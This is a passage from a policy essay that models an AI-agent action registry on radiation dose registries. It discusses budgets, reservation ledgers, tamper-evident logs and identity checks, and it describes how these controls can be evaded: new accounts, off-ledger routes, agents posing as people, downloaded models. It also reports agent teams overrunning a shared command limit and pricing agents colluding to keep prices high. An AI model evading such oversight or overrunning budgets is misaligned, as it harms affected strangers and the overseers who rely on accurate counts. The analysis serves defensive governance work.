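A running total for a model needs at least the last of these, and a total for an operator needs identity binding or something like it. Both totals work only if services record the identifier when agents use them and share their counts.

Operators of downloaded models can leave identifiers out or invent them. Services could refuse agents that have no verified identifier, which would give honest operators a reason to adopt one. But someone could still run an agent through an ordinary user's account, and websites often cannot detect this.

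## Which parts of a dose registry could work for AI systems

A running total of what an AI system does is most useful if there is a limit to compare it with, as a plant has when it decides whether to admit a contractor. That limit could be an action budget, which caps the total risk an AI system may accumulate or the number of certain actions it may take. Several researchers have designed action budgets, though only for agents with a single owner.

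### Existing proposals

The closest design is in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). It starts with a company whose fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, and the agents normally stay well below that. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for all fifty to buy at once. Every order is within its own limit, much as each of the contractor's four plants recorded an acceptable 12 mSv, but together the orders commit the company to far more than it can tolerate.

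Mohammadi's remedy is a single account for the whole company, run by software that the agents cannot alter. Before each purchase, the software makes a deliberately cautious estimate of how much the company could lose even after refunds and cancellations. In the simulation, this estimate came to 52 percent of the purchase price. The software adds it to the running total and refuses any purchase that would push the total over $250,000.

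In 300 simulated runs, agents with only individual limits exceeded the company's tolerance every time, reaching 2.4 times that amount on average. With a thousand agents, they reached 48 times the tolerance, or about $12 million. The shared account kept every run within the tolerance, but it let through only 14 percent of the buying that the alert set off, and once the budget was used up, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Mohammadi set the loss estimates correctly in the simulation, so it is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how a real company would fare.

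*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposed an earlier version for military agents. Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible, such as transmitting an authorisation to release weapons). When the running total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask a human for permission to continue. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows from insurance: software prices each action in advance and deducts the price from a reserve of capital. If too little is left, the software substitutes a safe default action or passes the decision to someone else.

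Singapore's government is developing a registry of the AI agents that about 150,000 public officers use, which will track the agents' ownership and activity, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that ministers are still assessing the need for it. Tin's registry would let anyone check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do, but it would not keep a running total as a dose registry does.

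None of these designs adds up actions across unrelated operators, so the rules and figures below illustrate how a registry might do it, except where they come from a named work.

| Part of a dose registry | Possible AI version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The millisievert | A separate count for each type of action, or a price in money | Harms have no common unit and may not add |
| One total per worker | One total per operator, plus a warning count per model version | New companies, accounts and model names |
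| Approved dosimetry service | Independent software that counts actions as they pass through it | Agents that take another route |
| Deduction for missing records | A small starting allowance until a balance arrives | Operators can start afresh in minutes |
| Check before the next job | A reservation before each action | Delay, and dependence on one service |
| Radiation passbook | A balance that carries the last host's signature | Countries that keep separate totals |

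### A unit for actions

Nobody has agreed on a unit for adding a payment to a deleted file or a leaked password, and such harms may not add at all. The weights in effective dose rest on decades of cancer data, and there is no comparable evidence for AI actions. It is easy to invent a score, and *AURA* (2025) combines several kinds of risk into one figure for each action. But on Sahoo's military scale, ten actions with a score of 0.1 use as much of the budget as one weapons release, and it is hard to argue that they do as much harm. Adding also fails when one event makes many losses worse at once. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company normally recovered about 75 percent of a purchase's value. When the alert cut this to 25 percent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs while the account still showed the company as safe. These are good reasons not to use a single figure for everything,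 but narrower budgets can avoid the need for a common unit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes budgets for agents that delegate work, and forbids exchanging one kind of unit for another without separate authorisation. A company could cap payments in dollars and deletions by number without deciding how many deletions equal a dollar. Radiation registries also add up small doses whose harm is in dispute. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* argues that current rules may be overly conservative, because studies have not shown significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates.

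### Whose total counts

A dose limit can stop a worker, who has only one body, but stopping one instance of a model leaves the others running. If 20 operators each run 50 instances of the same model version, and each instance uses 2 units of an action budget in a month (a unit might be one payment), the instances use 2,000 units in total.

| Total kept for | Units in the month | Who could act on it | How someone could escape it |
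|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 2 | The operator, by stopping that copy | Start another copy |
| One operator | 100 | Hosts and services, by refusing more actions | Open another account or company |
| One model version | 2,000 | The developer, by correcting or withdrawing the model | Rename or retrain a copy |

A limit per instance is useful when a single copy goes wrong, for example by making the same payment repeatedly. It cannot cap the total, because if each instance may use 2 units, an operator who wants 1,000 can start 500 instances.

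The operator is the nearest equivalent of the contractor, because it is a legal person whom a host can turn away. A total per operator would also follow a company that switches between models from different developers. But a company can deliberately split its record by setting up a subsidiary and asking for a second budget. Tin's idea of linking each agent to an accountable organisation would help, especially if the registry also recorded who owned that organisation, but it would not work if the ownership were hidden.

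A total for each model version could reveal a fault that every operator sees only once or twice, such as the break-in attempts spread across forty operators in the earlier example. It would work poorly as a limit, though. If the 20 operators shared a cap of 2,000 units, one of them could use most of it and leave nothing for the other 19, which had done nothing wrong. The developer could also reset the count by releasing a new version. The total would work better as an alarm that requires the developer to investigate when the count passes a certain level.

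Totals at different levels can work together. In Mohammadi's design, an action must fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow (a group of agents on one task) and the company. In a test with one out-of-control workflow, capping that workflow at 60 percent of the company's budget raised the share of other workflows' activity that got through from 48 to 89 percent.

The table also has no place for the total number of requests that different operators' agents make to one website. A dose limit protects the worker who wears the badge, but an action budget mostly protects other people from the agent. The equivalent of the worker may therefore be a website visited by forty operators' agents, which can add up the requests but has nobody to complain to.

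### Who does the counting

Employers issue badges, but an approved laboratory reads them. An AI registry could likewise require an independent service to count agents' actions, or it could let operators count their own agents' actions.

Self-reporting is cheaper, and software can make it harder to falsify. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a free program that logs each action and adds to every entry a fingerprint calculated from the one before. If someone changes an entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching. An operator could still delete a day's entries and recalculate the rest. To catch this, an outsider has to store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint from time to time. Suppose the outsider notes 5,000 entries on Monday evening and 5,800 on Wednesday evening. If the operator then removes 300 entries from Tuesday, the log has only 5,500 and the outsider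 can see that some are missing. But if the program was switched off on Tuesday and never wrote the entries, the outsider notices nothing, just as a dose registry misses the exposure of a worker who leaves their badge in a drawer.

An independent service can do better if every action must pass through it to reach the bank or website. Zhu and Wang's safety proof depends on this condition, which they call complete mediation. If an agent has a password that works without the service, it can take actions that the service doesn't count. For models on a developer's own platform or a cloud host, the platform is well placed to count actions. But its records would be weak evidence against its operator when the agents are the operator's own, as OpenAI's were in July 2026.

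Operators would object that such a service could read their business correspondence and slow down everything their agents do. But a registry could count only irreversible actions, such as payments and deleted records, which would leave out most of an agent's work, including most reading and drafting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, recommending that agents carry out reversible actions within their budget freely, while someone reviews irreversible ones beforehand.

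Whoever pays for the counting may also influence it. Laboratories work for the employers whose badges they read, so regulators license the laboratories. For AI systems, insurance might be another safeguard. Fortune (2026) reports on a proposed payment system for AI agents in which an underwriter can price the risk of a failure, charge a premium and reimburse the user if the failure happens. The underwriter would lose money by missing risky actions, so it would have a reason to want them all counted, but it would know only about the jobs it insures.

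### When the history is missing

Suppose operators have an allowance of 100 units a month. Halfway through the month a company takes over a group of agents from another operator and gets no records with them. A simple rule would give it half the allowance, since half the month remains:

100 × 15/30 = 50 units

The rule keeps the month's total within 100 units only if the previous operator used 50 or less. If the previous operator used 90, the total can reach 140. With the records, the new operator would have received 10. The American deduction for missing dose records has the same flaw.

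The flaw matters more for AI systems, because a contractor must find another plant willing to hire him, while an operator may be able to open a new account in minutes. Suppose one operator opens a new account every morning of a 30-day month, claims to have no history and spends the whole allowance each day. The accounts receive 100 units on the first day, 96.7 on the second and so on down to 3.3, which comes to

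100 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) / 30 = 1,550 units

or 15.5 times the limit. The worst case under the American rule, with a new plant every quarter, was 2.5 times.

The safe alternative is to allow nothing until the records arrive. A newcomer whose predecessor had spent only 10 units would then lose the use of the other 90 while it waited. That could mean weeks without pay in radiation work, but the wait between computers could be seconds. The previous host could cryptographically sign a statement that 90 units had been spent by the 15th, and the next host could check the signature at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend signed records for agents that work across organisations. They note that a signature shows the signer has committed to the record's accuracy, but doesn't prove that the action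 happened.

A strict rule seems workable for operators that have a previous host, but it is harder to apply to a new business with no history. A small starting allowance of, say, 10 units would let the business begin work and would limit what an old operator could gain from each new identity. An operator with thirty new identities would still get 300 units, so the allowance's effectiveness depends on how well applicants' identities are checked.

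### Reserving units before use

Even complete and honest records can be out of date by the time somebody uses them. Suppose three operators belong to one corporate group and share an action budget of 100 units a month. On the 10th, all three look up the total at the same moment and read "40 of 100 used". Each wants 50 units, calculates that 40 + 50 = 90, and goes ahead. The total is then

40 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 190

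The cardiologist with two employers had the same problem, but it developed over months. Agents could use up the three lots of 50 in seconds, so more frequent reports would not solve it.

A ledger that reserves units before use does. *Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling agents, states the rule precisely. A request may go ahead only if

units used + units reserved + units requested ≤ limit

and the ledger must check this and record the new reservation in a single step, so that no other request can slip in between. The first operator asks for 50, and 40 + 0 + 50 is 90, so it gets them. The second also asks for 50, but 40 + 50 + 50 is 140. *Pollard*'s rule would simply refuse. If the ledger offers what is left instead, the second operator gets 10 and the third gets nothing. When an operator finishes, it reports what it used, and the ledger releases the rest. If the first operator needed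 only 30 of its 50 units, the third could then have 20.

| Arrangement | Units granted | Highest total | If the connection to the ledger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator reads the total, then spends | 50, 50, 50 | 190 | Operators rely on old figures |
| The group divides the remaining 60 units in advance | 20, 20, 20 | 100 | Each operator can still use its share |
| Each operator reserves units before use | 50, 10, 0 | 100 | Nobody can start a new action |

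Showing everyone an up-to-date total may not be enough to keep them within a shared limit. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this with teams of three AI agents that could run 20 commands between them. Without help, the teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and they still did so in four out of five when they could see the live count. When the surrounding software held the count and refused the 21st command, no team went over, and the teams made no less progress on their tasks. Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, and Heng works for an AI company, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

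A reservation also has to end at some point, which is hard to do safely. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two payments, split between two agents. One agent makes its payment. The other sends its own, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes that the agent has failed and returns the unit to the budget. The first agent spends it. Then the delayed payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two. No waiting period is long enough to rule this out, because a lost reply and a payment that never happened look the same from outside. Zhu and Wang would keep the unit reserved until the bank confirms that it made the payment, or certifies that it did not and never will. If the answer never comes, the unit stays reserved permanently. *Pollard* lets reservations expire, which frees the units of an agent that has crashed but allows some late actions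 over the limit.

The delay is probably small. In Mohammadi's test, the ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, although it ran on a single machine and saved nothing to disk. A ledger on the other side of the world might take a tenth of a second to respond. At that speed, it would have added about half an hour to the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the five-day attack in July. A tenth of a second per action would be too slow for high-speed trading but acceptable for most office work. Agents could reduce the delay by reserving units in batches, but this would tie up some units that they never use.

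Dependence on one service is the more serious drawback. If the ledger breaks down, every operator has to stop, and its owner has power over all of them. An attacker could also reserve the whole budget and use none of it. Zhu and Wang prove that part of this problem is unavoidable. If two groups of agents lose contact while both are free to use the same unit, both might use it. The only safe way to let them carry on is to divide the units in advance, as the hospital and the clinic could divide the cardiologist's limit. The three operators could combine the two methods by holding 10 units each and leaving 30 in the ledger. A breakdown would then slow them down without stopping them, and the total still could not pass 100.

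Nobody has shown that such a ledger works at the scale of a national registry. Zhu and Wang tested theirs with two processes on simulated failures. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets. Its remedy works inside one program, and it leaves a shared reservation service to future work.

### Reasons to under-report

An operator near its limit stands to lose business, so like the subcontractor at Fukushima it could gain from a low count. The motive may be stronger than in radiation work, because a worker who hides a dose risks their own health, while the harm from an AI agent often falls on strangers. Reid and colleagues note that when pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, the companies that run them usually profit and the customers pay. They also argue that voluntary restraint does not last when agents share a limited resource, because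 an operator that holds back soon loses out to those that don't.

A registry for AI systems could detect under-reporting by collecting the same figure from both parties to a transaction. If an operator reports 60 payments by its agents and the banks report 85, somebody should ask about the other 25. No radiation registry can do this, because a dose has no second party who could report it. The comparison works only if the banks can recognise an agent's payment, and it cannot help with actions inside the operator's own systems, such as deleting files.

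Companies have so far offered to share incidents but not totals. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, wants its members to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would be a change, since OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare portal. As with the EU's incident rules, the deadline would start only once a company had recognised that something was wrong.

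### Commercial secrets

An AI registry would need little of the detail about AI use that a company may fear showing its rivals. From the passbook, the French plant learns that the welder received 6.4 mSv in Belgium, but not what he welded. An AI ledger could record only the operator, the type of action, the number of units and the time. But a monthly count of payments can reveal a company's sales, so the ledger's owner would have to keep individual totals private and could not be a competitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy and the lack of infrastructure for sharing among the main obstacles to tracking how people use AI.

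AI Frontiers, a newsletter, suggests having a neutral third party hold the sensitive data about agents and disclose it only through legal process after an agent has caused harm. That would suit investigations, but a running limit requires someone to check the totals every day, so the ledger would need access to at least the balance.

Banks offer a precedent for rivals pooling records. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that AI companies copy the groups in which financial firms share signs of fraud without revealing proprietary data. Singapore's central bank is testing a more ambitious approach with five banks, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. The banks pool transaction data because a victim's money can pass through several of them within minutes and each sees only its own part. The trial has no published results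 yet. The banks also all want to stop the same criminals, an incentive AI companies may lack, since an operator that shares its totals mainly gives others a reason to restrict it.

### Foreign operators

An operator may have its office in one country, use a host in another and send its agents to websites in a third. If each country kept its own ledger with its own allowance of 100 units, an operator active in three countries could use 300. One solution, suggested by the passbook, is to give each operator one home ledger and have foreign services ask for a recent signed balance before letting its agents act. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that Tin proposed something similar for identity, a form of passport for agents backed by a registry that could connect with those of other countries. Singapore is also testing whether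 the internet's domain name system, which already works across borders, could identify agents, and in October 2026 it demonstrated a version with four technology companies.

Identifying an agent does not determine how much it may do. Its home country could set a generous limit to attract business, or run a ledger that nobody else trusted. Europe has struggled to link its dose registries even though its countries follow the same directive and measure dose in the same unit. A website could refuse agents from countries with weak ledgers, but it would lose customers.

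### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case, since no host counts what a downloaded copy does. A strict ledger might make this worse by driving operators with something to hide towards such copies. Like REIRS without the radiographers in the Agreement States, the resulting totals would fully cover the well-regulated part of the industry but miss some of the riskier work.

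The gap would be smaller if services counted each action regardless of which model was behind it. Fixed monitors in radiation protection work similarly, measuring the radiation in a room regardless of who walks through it. A bank could refuse any automated payment without a reservation, whether the agent used a commercial service or a copy of a model on someone's laptop. The same rule could cover new cloud servers or large orders from a supplier, because the seller can refuse those too.

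A registry for AI systems would not cover an agent that poses as a person or one that never needs anyone's permission. A downloaded model can search public websites for weaknesses or post messages under invented names without permission from a bank or a host. Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents work on the open internet to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.
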